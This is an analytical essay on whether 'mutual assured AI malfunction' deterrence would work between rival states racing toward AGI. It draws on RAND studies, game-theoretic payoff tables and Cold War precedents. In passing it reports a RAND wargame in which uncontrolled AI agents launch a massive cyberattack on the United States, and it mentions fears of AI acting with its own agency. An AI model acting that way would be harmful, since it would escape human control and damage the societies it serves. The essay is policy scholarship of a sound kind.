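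Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied the same choice without putting numbers on it in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has four variables that closely fit the inequality, and Clark (2025) quotes them in *Import AI 430*. The first, the character of the expected shift in power, covers *a* and *D*. The second, the effectiveness of the available kinds of attack, is *s*, and the third, their cost, is *r* × *W*. The fourth is how inevitable conflict seems, whether as open war or as excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger. A government that thinks conflict is coming anyway will see little added risk in a strike.

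Burdette and Demelash applied these variables to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In their account, leaders would have to believe that AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably, that this will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force can prevent it without setting off a general war. A government that believed all this "might roll the iron dice", but few governments are likely to, which may be why the probability is low.

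Their other main finding is more awkward for MAIM, which needs the state that is behind to attack. They think a preventive attack is relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent another state's. The inequality suggests why the leader might be readier to use force. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works, may have better weapons because of it, and has less to fear from retaliation.

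### How large a shift leaders expect

Fearon, who described the commitment problem thirty years earlier, argues in a chapter of the same RAND and Perry World House collection that AGI probably would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, rivals have little reason to strike. Nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made one country enormously rich, it still could not safely invade a nuclear power.

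To escape retaliation, the AGI's owner would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation realistically. Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or choosing among its options at random.

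A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because an enemy can deliver a bomb without a missile. It could smuggle small devices into the country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs, or hide them on the seabed. Fearon notes that Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently partly because it worried about American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, *a* is small. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 in the example reduces the expected benefit of a strike from 15 to 5, and the rival should then strike only if it estimates the risk of war at below 5 per cent.

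Fearon also criticises the habit of assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If that assumption were right, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI work everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make no sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Fearon intends this as a reason to reject the assumption, though Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres comes close to accepting the conclusion.

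Fearon's argument does not remove one motive for sabotage, the fear that AI might become a threat in its own right, with its own agency. He says he has no considered view on whether it might. A government that fears an uncontrolled superintelligence would get little reassurance from knowing that its submarines would survive. He also concedes that he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he regards near-universal mind control as fanciful.

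Another part of Fearon's analysis may imply that a rival's threat is more credible. Strength and skill decide conventional wars, he suggests, but a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A state that believed it was about to lose its independence would care a great deal, probably more than the leader cared about finishing its project on time. Fearon's reassurance therefore works only if the rival government accepts it; otherwise, that government would have both a strong motive and a credible threat.

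Mueller thinks deterrence depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe about it. AGI's advocates have promised unstoppable offensive power, defences strong enough to stop a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate an adversary's political system. A leader who believes any of these promises may feel pressure to act, even if they would be hard to fulfil. Burdette and Demelash likewise find that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for developing it first.

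Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that telling officials how powerful AI may become carries a risk, even though it seems obviously right, because the officials who are most convinced are also the most likely to consider an attack. Mueller advises Washington not to oversell AGI's military potential while the United States leads the race. He doubts that this will achieve much, because companies have strong incentives to oversell AGI to attract investment and the government has comparatively little influence on the discussion.

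RAND's crisis exercises offer some evidence that beliefs of this kind affect choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players acting as senior officials recommended an American response to a crisis over AI. Players who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. However, this was a game, and the players were advising an American president rather than a Chinese one.

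### What Beijing and Moscow appear to believe

Neither the Chinese nor the Russian government appears to have commented officially on MAIM. Governments seldom announce plans for sabotage, so outsiders can infer little from this silence about what either would do, and have to guess from more general evidence.

Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at 70 per cent, where disempowerment means either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. He thinks Chinese leaders might not expect this, partly because influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If these sceptics prevail and are wrong, China may concentrate on new designs that need less computing power, and an American superintelligence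 could take it by surprise. Spies can also report what a laboratory has built, but forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder. Delaney adds that the Chinese establishment may struggle to take futuristic talk of dominance seriously.

China's published policy suggests that its leaders expect much of the benefit of AI to come from using it widely rather than from reaching some threshold first. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry and daily life and sets targets for how widely people should use it. A government with this policy could still worry privately about a superintelligence.

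Mueller raises the possibility that Chinese leaders are content to be fast followers. They might let the Americans reach AGI, steal or copy what they need, and count on China to put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, since it would interrupt the research that Chinese spies were trying to collect. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

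Following the leader in AI is safe only if the gap stays small, and a country short of computing power cannot count on that. China's government could therefore be unworried about American progress for years and then abruptly change its mind, perhaps after a stolen model failed to close the gap. By then, the leader might be well into recursive self-improvement.

Russia's best-known statement on AI is more alarming. In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that a monopoly would be undesirable and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it took the lead. His claim about ruling the world is close to the belief that Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive attack, and it came from the president of a nuclear power with no leading AI project. But it was one remark at a school event, made when AI was far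 less capable, so it is a weak basis for predicting what Russia would do.

### What would deter the attacker

An attack on an American AI project would risk a very severe response. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved the option of using nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, which it said could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States and its allies. The Biden administration's 2022 review was narrower, but still gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring a small range of very damaging non-nuclear attacks. Neither review specifies whether an attack on a data centre would qualify, and this ambiguity may worry an attacker.

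Delaney thinks Chinese leaders could reasonably expect fierce retaliation, especially for physical strikes on American soil or if Washington had publicly promised it. AI infrastructure also supports the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a strike that China meant to be limited to one project might look like the start of a general war.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND author, concludes that the threat behind MAIM "just isn't credible". It argues that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. This objection is strong when the threat is a missile attack on an entire industry. It is weaker when the target is a single national project with a few large sites, or when the attackers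 are hackers, who don't need to reach the other country's territory.

Threats to retaliate against smaller attacks are less convincing. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese arsenals probably discourage large attacks on infrastructure, but that below some uncertain threshold an attacker could act with little or no risk of a nuclear response. American and Russian leaders have both repeatedly failed to carry out threats over the past decade. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter the attacker either. A state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own weaker AI industry to cripple its opponent's, which Mueller and two colleagues have compared to trading a rook for a queen. The victim would then have to threaten something worse than damage to the attacker's AI projects, and threats to escalate are easier to doubt.

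The attacker might also hide its identity. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as members of the National Security Council. Each run began with a massive cyberattack on the United States that the government was struggling to attribute. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting without human control, and they stressed the need to find out quickly who was responsible. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack.

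The exercise suggests that a saboteur who stayed hidden could at least delay retaliation, and that a frightened government might blame the wrong state. But the players faced a general cyberattack, and a government whose leading AI laboratory had just suffered unexplained damage would have far fewer suspects.

Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal may also have smaller effects. The table compares two methods the rival could use, with invented numbers and with domination and war again counted as losses of 100 each. Covert sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 3 per cent chance of causing a war, so its expected loss from war is 3. Missile strikes have a 70 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 40 per cent chance of causing a war, so their expected loss from war is 40.

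| Rival's estimate that the project would yield dominance | Loss avoided by covert sabotage (cost 3) | Loss avoided by missile strikes (cost 40) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 7 | Do nothing |
| 30% | 6 | 21 | Covert sabotage |
| 90% | 18 | 63 | Missile strikes |

A sceptical government does nothing, even when sabotage has little downside. A worried one uses sabotage but not missiles. A government that is nearly certain of the danger gains more from missiles (63 − 40 = 23) than from sabotage (18 − 3 = 15), despite the large risk of war. The middle row is roughly what MAIM's proponents expect. They also have to hope that no rival moves from the middle row to the bottom one without first trying sabotage and diplomacy.

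Mueller describes two further ways the leader could reduce the temptation to attack. It could make an attack less likely to succeed by protecting its sites and spreading its work across them, or it could make peace more attractive by sharing technology and being more open. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour the first approach and want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient whatever course the technology takes. Greater resilience lowers *s* and therefore the attacker's expected gain. It is also almost the opposite of the mutual vulnerability that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot fully pursue both.

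Protection also deters only if an attack requires a lot of resources. An army that expects to fail will usually not invade, because an invasion takes many lives and a lot of money whether or not it succeeds. A hacking team can attempt sabotage with very few resources, so the attempt may be worthwhile even with a small chance of success if the attacker does not expect to be caught.

### Whether norms would hold a rival back

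Governments generally treat training an AI model as a legitimate commercial activity, and no treaty forbids it. Mueller notes that under international law a preemptive war may be legal, but a preventive one, such as an attack on an unfinished AI project, usually is not. Delaney considers physical strikes on another country's civilian AI projects far outside present norms, although cyberattacks have become normal. Delaney therefore expects that China would have to radically rethink its foreign and military policy before launching such a strike, and that it might not do so in time.

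Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms can change and that the bid for dominance is itself the aggressive act. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is a partial precedent, because the United States acted against a deployment that broke no clear rule of international law. The Soviet Union had stationed missiles in Cuba with the Cuban government's consent and had not fired any of them, but President Kennedy treated their presence as intolerable, blockaded the island and prepared to attack it.

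Countries that break the norm against preventive attack have not always been punished severely. The UN Security Council condemned Israel's Osirak raid unanimously, with the United States voting in favour, but imposed no sanctions. Norms probably do make a strike worse for the attacker, mainly by turning other countries against it. They could easily stop a government that is merely uneasy, but probably not one that believes its survival is at stake.

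The Cuban missile crisis is a better precedent for threatening an attack than for carrying one out. Kennedy could show the world photographs of the missiles, and he chose a blockade rather than an immediate attack. A government worried about an intelligence recursion would have much weaker evidence to publish, and other countries might conclude that it was just trying to cripple a commercial competitor.

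### What states chose in earlier cases

The United States considered attacking both of its main communist rivals before they had large nuclear arsenals. Some in the American armed forces supported preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1950, but President Truman's advisers rejected it that year in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper. They argued that most Americans would find it repugnant, and that an atomic attack alone would not make Moscow surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning most of Europe and Asia. In terms of the inequality, *s* was low and *r* × *W* was very high.

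The United States also considered using force against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would help to limit the programme, possibly by force. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. State Department officials argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power, and Fearon now makes a similar argument about AGI. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the following month.

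Five years later, after Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their shared border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow struck China's nuclear facilities. Washington made clear that it opposed the idea, and Moscow did not attack. By then China had a few nuclear weapons.

These cases count against the third premise. Powerful governments seriously considered preventive attacks on hostile states that were about to become much more dangerous, and decided against them. The countries whose nuclear programmes were attacked in peacetime had no bomb, and nobody has yet attacked a nuclear power merely to halt a technology programme.

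The record is less discouraging for MAIM when motives are compared. In an earlier statistical study covering 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when they had already fought its owner, when the two had very different foreign-policy interests, and when the owner was highly autocratic. All three indicate how threatened the attacker felt. The United States could tolerate a Soviet or Chinese bomb because it had more bombs of its own. A state facing a rival's superintelligence would not have that reassurance if it believed its own deterrent was about to become useless.

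Nuclear weapons also do not protect a country from every attack on its territory. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to strike airfields and destroy nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was already fighting a full-scale war for its survival, so the attack added much less risk than it would have in peacetime. This supports Delaney's view that sabotage would seem less extreme once a war over Taiwan had begun.

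The governments that held back often did so by postponing the decision, an option the inequality leaves out. In the first example, the rival gains 15 − 10 = 5 by striking at once. Suppose that *a* = 0.3 reflects ignorance, and that within six months spies will establish whether the true figure is 0.6 or zero, which are equally likely. Suppose also that the leader uses the delay to add spare sites, which lowers *s* from 0.5 to 0.4. If *a* turns out to be 0.6, the rival strikes and gains 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 14. If it turns out to be zero, the rival does nothing and avoids a pointless risk of war. Waiting therefore gains the rival 14 / 2 = 7 on average, more than the 5 from striking at once.

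If *s* fell to 0.3 over the same six months, a strike after bad news would gain only 8, waiting would be worth 4, and the rival should attack immediately without knowing whether the project was dangerous. Waiting and attacking immediately are equally good if the chance of success after six months is one in three. A rival will therefore tend to wait as long as it expects its sabotage to keep working and its spies to learn something useful. If it expects either to fail, it has a reason to attack early, on poor evidence.

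## Would the threat stop the leading state?

The leading state may go ahead with its project even if it knows that a rival is able and willing to sabotage it. The fourth premise of the deterrence argument is that the leader, expecting sabotage, would decide that a bid for dominance is not worth the consequences. That decision depends on what the leader would lose by stopping as well as on what it would suffer by continuing.

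### Why halting may cost as much as an attack

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises an objection to the MAIM proposal that Hendrycks and Khoja later quoted and tried to answer. Whether a government gives in to the threat and halts its AI development, or ignores the threat and is attacked, it loses its programme. Because the loss is essentially the same, even a threat that the leading state fully believes might not stop it. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because a state that holds back its missiles keeps its cities.

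David Abecassis argues in MIRI's analysis that an attack may even delay a state less than halting would. He expects sabotage to slow a project without ending it, since developers can go back to saved versions. A government that halted for two years would then lose twice as much time as one that lost six months to each of two attacks. Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis between states. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that this is a small sample and that players have much less to lose than real governments.

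Abecassis sets seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The leader can't do the dangerous thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The leader believes it has the capability to respond.
5. The leader believes it has the will to respond.
6. The response would cost the leader more than it stands to gain.
7. The leader responds to costs and benefits.

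The first five conditions concern whether rivals can see the bid, stop it and bring themselves to act. Even if those hold, the last two may fail. On the sixth, Abecassis points out that MAIM's proponents describe the stakes as total, with permanent dominance for the winner and subjugation or destruction for the loser. A government that believes this will accept a great deal of damage for a chance of winning, so the more convincingly proponents argue that superintelligence brings dominance, the harder it is to deter a state from seeking it.

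On the seventh, Abecassis sees reasons for both hope and worry. Governments tend to avoid risk, and one that expected to waste a huge investment might hold back even if the average outcome favoured going on. But leaders who fear a looming crisis, or face pressure at home, sometimes gamble. Private companies also do most of the work on AI, and they will continue unless the government orders them to stop. Abecassis thinks it might hesitate to do so for fear of ruining its only chance of winning.

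Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the leader refuses to stop. A leader that resists has to divert money and staff from research to protect its project before anyone has attacked it, which slows its bid. By refusing inspections and ignoring warnings, it also reveals its intentions, and its rivals can then justify sterner measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected this response.

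Protection would probably slow the leader, but the delay may be too short to matter. If spreading a project over several sites sets it back 2.4 months a year, as in the earlier illustration, a six-month lead would last two and a half years. That may be long enough to attempt an intelligence recursion.

Their point about intentions is weaker, because states have other reasons to protect data centres. The UAE began to redesign its AI campus after Iranian drones hit Amazon's buildings. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States build resilience even if it is not trying to win the race, partly so that a conflict would not disrupt its technological progress. A rival would therefore often be wrong to treat a fortified data centre as proof of a bid for dominance.

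The reply also supports a weaker claim than the fourth premise. If the leader continues more slowly and at greater expense, the threat has done some good but has not deterred the bid for dominance.

### The leader's choice in numbers

Some invented numbers show when a rational leader would stop. Suppose that halting costs it 40. If it presses on, it has a 20 per cent chance of achieving dominance, which is worth 100, and an 80 per cent chance that sabotage ends the project. In that case it loses the same 40 plus an extra cost *E*, which covers any harm the rival does beyond wrecking the project. Pressing on is then worth

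0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × (40 + *E*) = −12 − 0.8*E*

Halting is worth −40, so pressing on is the better choice unless *E* exceeds 35. If *E* is zero, the leader should press on however small its chance of success, because it loses 40 by halting and at most 40 by pressing on. Rehman and his co-authors describe this case.

Now suppose that the rival offers to halt too, and that both sides may keep using AI for civilian purposes, so that the leader loses only 10 by halting. Halting is then better than pressing on even if *E* is zero, but only slightly (−10 against −12), and a leader that put its chance of success above about 21 per cent would still press on.

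| Leader's chance of success if it presses on | Extra cost needed to stop it if halting costs 40 | Extra cost needed if a reciprocal halt costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | None |
| 20% | 35 | None |
| 50% | 140 | 80 |

If sabotage is unreliable, the rival has to threaten much more harm. A leader with an even chance of success would stop only if failure meant losing 140 on top of the project, which is more than dominance is worth to it. Deterrence is harder still if, as Abecassis worries, sabotage merely delays the leader. If the leader loses 15 instead of 40 from a failed bid because it soon rebuilds, then with a 20 per cent chance of success it will halt alone only if it expects failure to bring an extra loss of 60. Even the reciprocal halt now requires an extra loss of 22.5.

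The threat therefore needs either to put more than the project at risk or to come with an attractive way for the leader to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors take the first approach at the top of their escalation ladder, where states threaten things unrelated to AI. Abecassis objects that this changes deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which strategists often consider less stable and more likely to escalate. The leader can also threaten the rival's ports and power stations in return.

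Offering the leading state an attractive way to stop seems more promising, and MAIM already does this in part. Its suggested red line is a recursion, so a state that respects it can keep building and selling AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja want the threats to push developers towards less risky methods. A leader that gives up only the recursion loses much less than its whole programme, which is a good answer to Rehman and his co-authors. That answer is weaker if rivals find the line too hard to monitor and draw an earlier one that rules out more ordinary work.

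For that reason, the leader would probably give up more by halting at Abecassis's earlier line, drawn at chips and data centres. But its chance of success would still be low at that point, and the table shows how much that reduces the harm a rival has to threaten. Abecassis also suggests studying agreements that combine threats with inducements, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI.

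Threats and inducements work better together, because the leader has to believe that its rival will halt too. Suppose the leader thinks its rival might cheat and achieve dominance, a loss of 100 for the leader. With *E* at zero, a chance of cheating above about 2 per cent makes pressing on better than the reciprocal halt. With *E* at 35, the leader accepts the halt as long as the chance of cheating is below one in three. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that wary states will not agree to halt voluntarily unless they can detect violations and stop them.

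### Resisting the threat

The leading state might also try to weaken the threat. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the United States need not concede to MAIM, because it can deter its rivals too. Under their alternative, hardening, concealment and threats of massive retaliation would leave China unsure where to strike, whether sabotage would work and how Washington would respond. This approach would also keep a decisive American victory possible. They present it as an option but do not clearly recommend it.

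A promise of massive retaliation is hard to believe when the attack is small or covert. The leader may also doubt its rival's threats. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might mistake a serious threat for a bluff. He thinks China could correct this by escalating gradually. In the meantime, each government might expect the other to back down.

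Hardening would not protect a project against every kind of sabotage. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden flaws into American models, or merely claim that it had, and the United States might then not trust its own AI with military tasks. This would reduce what the leader could gain without destroying anything. If such doubts cut the value of success in the example from 100 to 50, an extra cost of 22.5 would be enough to stop the leader, instead of 35. A false claim would have to be believable, though, and American engineers would look for the flaws.

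Hardening might also make deterrence less stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), favour deterrence of this sort because it slows both sides down, but they warn that if projects could resist hackers and saboteurs, rivals would have only missile strikes left to threaten, a situation they call dangerously unstable. A confident leader could see it as an advantage, because a rival that had to choose between launching missiles and doing nothing would often do nothing.

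The leading state could keep its research secret even if satellites found the buildings. Delaney reasons that if Washington thought China would very probably attack and the United States would then back down, it might do best not to race, or at least not to race visibly. A threat that only persuades the leading state to hide its work could leave rivals worse informed and no safer.

The leader can also try to finish before its rival can attack. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state able to reach superintelligence before an attack landed could then prevent the attack, which in effect gives it a veto over its rival's strategy. A threat tied to a recursion might therefore encourage the leader to prepare quietly and run the recursion as fast as possible. If the leader could finish in 10 weeks and its rival needed 13 to respond, as in an earlier example,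 the response would come too late. Rushing is risky for the leader too, because it leaves less time for safety checks and makes losing control more likely.

Burdette and Demelash's findings suggest that a state with a monopoly on AGI might consider the most aggressive course, sabotaging its rivals first. But an attack on Chinese AI laboratories would not disable the Chinese hackers and missiles that threaten American data centres, and it would give China a reason to use them. It would not restrain Russia either. Since October 2022 the United States has used a milder method, restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which slows a rival's progress without an attack.

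Delaney also mentions a gentler approach for people who want the United States to race: Washington could use confidence-building measures and public commitments to persuade China that the United States does not intend to crush it. Mazarr goes further and proposes that both countries formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, become more resilient, and invest enough to keep either from falling decisively behind. Such promises face the commitment problem that Fearon describes.

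Domestic politics may decide whether the leader resists. Wildeford and Delaney think opponents could portray negotiations under threat as weakness or as giving in to blackmail, which might prevent a settlement both countries needed. Fear of war could also push Washington into a settlement it should have refused. Delaney expects American public opinion to favour backing down. He argues that Americans do not regard world dominance as a priority and would care more about avoiding nuclear war if it seemed likely. Most American objectives can also be met in a world where China remains a great power.

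He adds that a president would not have to admit to yielding. The government could say that it was slowing down because of its own safety worries, and the heads of the largest American AI companies have said plenty that would support this explanation. But if the United States seeks as much power as it can get, as offensive realists say states do, it might accept the risk of war.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

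Many of these arguments depend on how much a state gains by speeding up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the choice for two identical countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country will develop AGI, defined as a technology with very different payoffs from existing AI. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives *B*, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or a great-power war.

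Accelerating against a rival that holds back raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, so the country gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If *c* is larger, it is a coordination game with two equilibria, outcomes that neither country can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one both hold back, and in the other both accelerate. For example, if *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24.

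| What the two countries do | A country's payoff if *c* = 15 | A country's payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 69 | 54 |
| Both accelerate | 45 | 30 |
| It holds back alone | 21 | 6 |

When the shared danger lowers each country's payoff by 15, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, and both end up with 45 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When the danger lowers payoffs by 30, neither gains by abandoning a mutual halt. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still prefers to accelerate, because it gets 30 instead of 6. It will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. Abraham and colleagues' model thus produces either the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of a race assume or the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, depending on how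 dangerous leaders believe acceleration to be.

In a second version, the countries invest round after round, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, they earn returns from ordinary progress. If each keeps to one pace throughout, a mutual agreement to hold back is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

Here *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* is the return to each country while both hold back, and *F* is the return to a country that accelerates alone. In the example with *c* = 15, the bracket after the multiplication sign equals 9. For restraint to last, holding back must return at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and at least 9 more if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

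Countries can also base their choices on each other's past actions. Each might hold back until its rival accelerates, and then accelerate for good. This keeps both at the baseline if AGI is distant enough and mutual restraint brings better returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. But AGI's arrival ends the game, so a country that wins by accelerating never faces the punishment.

The model does not include sabotage, but suppose that a country that accelerates loses an extra *s* to its rival's sabotage. With *c* = 15, mutual restraint becomes stable once *s* exceeds 24 − 15 = 9. If *s* exceeds 24, holding back is the better choice even against a rival that accelerates. Both thresholds are small compared with the prize of 100, because a country that holds back in this model continues to develop AI and keeps an even chance of winning. This supports the earlier conclusion that a threat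 works best if it leaves the leader a worthwhile alternative.

A symmetrical game may not describe a leader and a follower well. A country that already has an 80 per cent chance of winning can gain little by speeding up. If winning is worth 80 and accelerating would raise the country's chance to 95 per cent, it would gain 0.15 × 80 = 12. That is less than the 15 it would lose by accelerating, so it would hold back without any threat. A comfortable lead might therefore make a state more cautious, though a government that wanted dominance and not just first place could still choose to hurry.

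Abraham and colleagues list other assumptions that might change the result. A latecomer might benefit from the leader's work, which would raise *B*. Accidents caused by haste could provoke a public backlash that slowed the country that had accelerated. The United States may be more interested in building the best models, and China in spreading them through its economy. The two governments may also disagree about the risks or hide what they know. The report mainly recommends finding ways to establish a shared view of the dangers and to verify that both sides are keeping to an agreement, because in all of its games a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to.

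### What leaders said about winning in 2026

Donald Trump's public statements place the United States in the version of the game where everyone accelerates. On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on companies to slow down deliberately, Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He allowed that the authorities "can put guardrails" on AI, but said that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating its risks. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he worried about losing the American lead over China and thought that winning would itself help to address the dangers.

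Trump repeated the slogan on social media on 21 September and then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI (Homeland Security Newswire, *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China*, 2026). He has also insisted that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else and will stay ahead (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

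In the terms of the RAND model, Trump talks as if *A* were much larger than *B* and *c* were small. In these remarks he says that slowing down would let China gain ground, but he never mentions the risk that MAIM depends on, that China might attack if the United States sped up. The remarks are weak evidence of what he privately expects, because a president has little reason to tell a rival that its threats are working. He also wasn't discussing a recursion, the step that the threat is supposed to prevent. But a government that felt deterred would probably show some interest in limits that both sides could accept, and his speech to the United Nations suggested the opposite.

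The evidence about Chinese leaders is less direct and comes mostly from foreign scholars interpreting their policies. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not see a profound strategic disadvantage approaching, which fits their government's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. A scholar writing for Homeland Security Newswire thinks Beijing presents unregulated AI as a common threat rather than a race.

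If these interpretations are correct, China has little reason to threaten sabotage at present, and the United States has received no threat to heed or ignore. A reciprocal halt would also be easier to negotiate, because a government that regards AI as a shared danger gives up less by agreeing to one. An American president who believes that the winner takes everything would see the same halt as a much greater sacrifice.

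## Would the standoff be stable?

The last premise is that the standoff lasts. A balance between hostile states can fail in several ways, and guarding against one failure can make another more likely. Strategists call a balance crisis-stable if neither side would gain by striking first when tension is high, and arms-race stable if it survives new technology. Escalation is a separate problem, because rivals that never launch an all-out attack may still exchange small attacks that grow larger.

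### Striking first in a crisis

The economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) shaped the theory of nuclear deterrence, showed how two states that both want peace can still attack each other because each fears that the other is about to. Suppose a state loses 20 if it strikes first, 80 if its rival does, and nothing if neither does. It should then strike whenever it thinks an attack on itself is more than 25 per cent likely (20/80). Its rival can reason the same way, so each side's fear increases the other's. If the victim can always hit back hard, so that the state striking first loses 76 instead of 20, the threshold rises to 95 per cent, and even a nervous government can wait. Missiles hidden on submarines had this calming effect in the Cold War.

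In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, but MAIM requires both sides to keep a first strike ready. His earlier essay with Rehman and Mueller warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's projects with near paranoia.

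Mazarr is right about the inversion, but MAIM does not recreate the nuclear danger exactly. A nuclear first strike is tempting when it destroys the weapons the enemy would use to reply. Wrecking a data centre leaves the victim's hackers and missiles untouched, so the victim can retaliate almost as well as before, and the threshold for attacking stays high. The pressure to act early comes from the fear that the opportunity will vanish. A saboteur's best weapon may be a software flaw that the other side could repair any day, and a fast recursion would leave little warning time. A state in that position has reason to hurry even if it is sure nobody is about to attack it.

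LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, points out in a commentary that a country with the only AGI might be tempted to start a war of conquest before its rivals built their own. Rivals who expected this would have another reason to strike before the AGI was ready.

Governments are more likely to make mistakes when they act in a hurry. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario was running on the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. A government that suspects a rival has begun an intelligence recursion has no second set of sensors that could confirm or rule it out so quickly.

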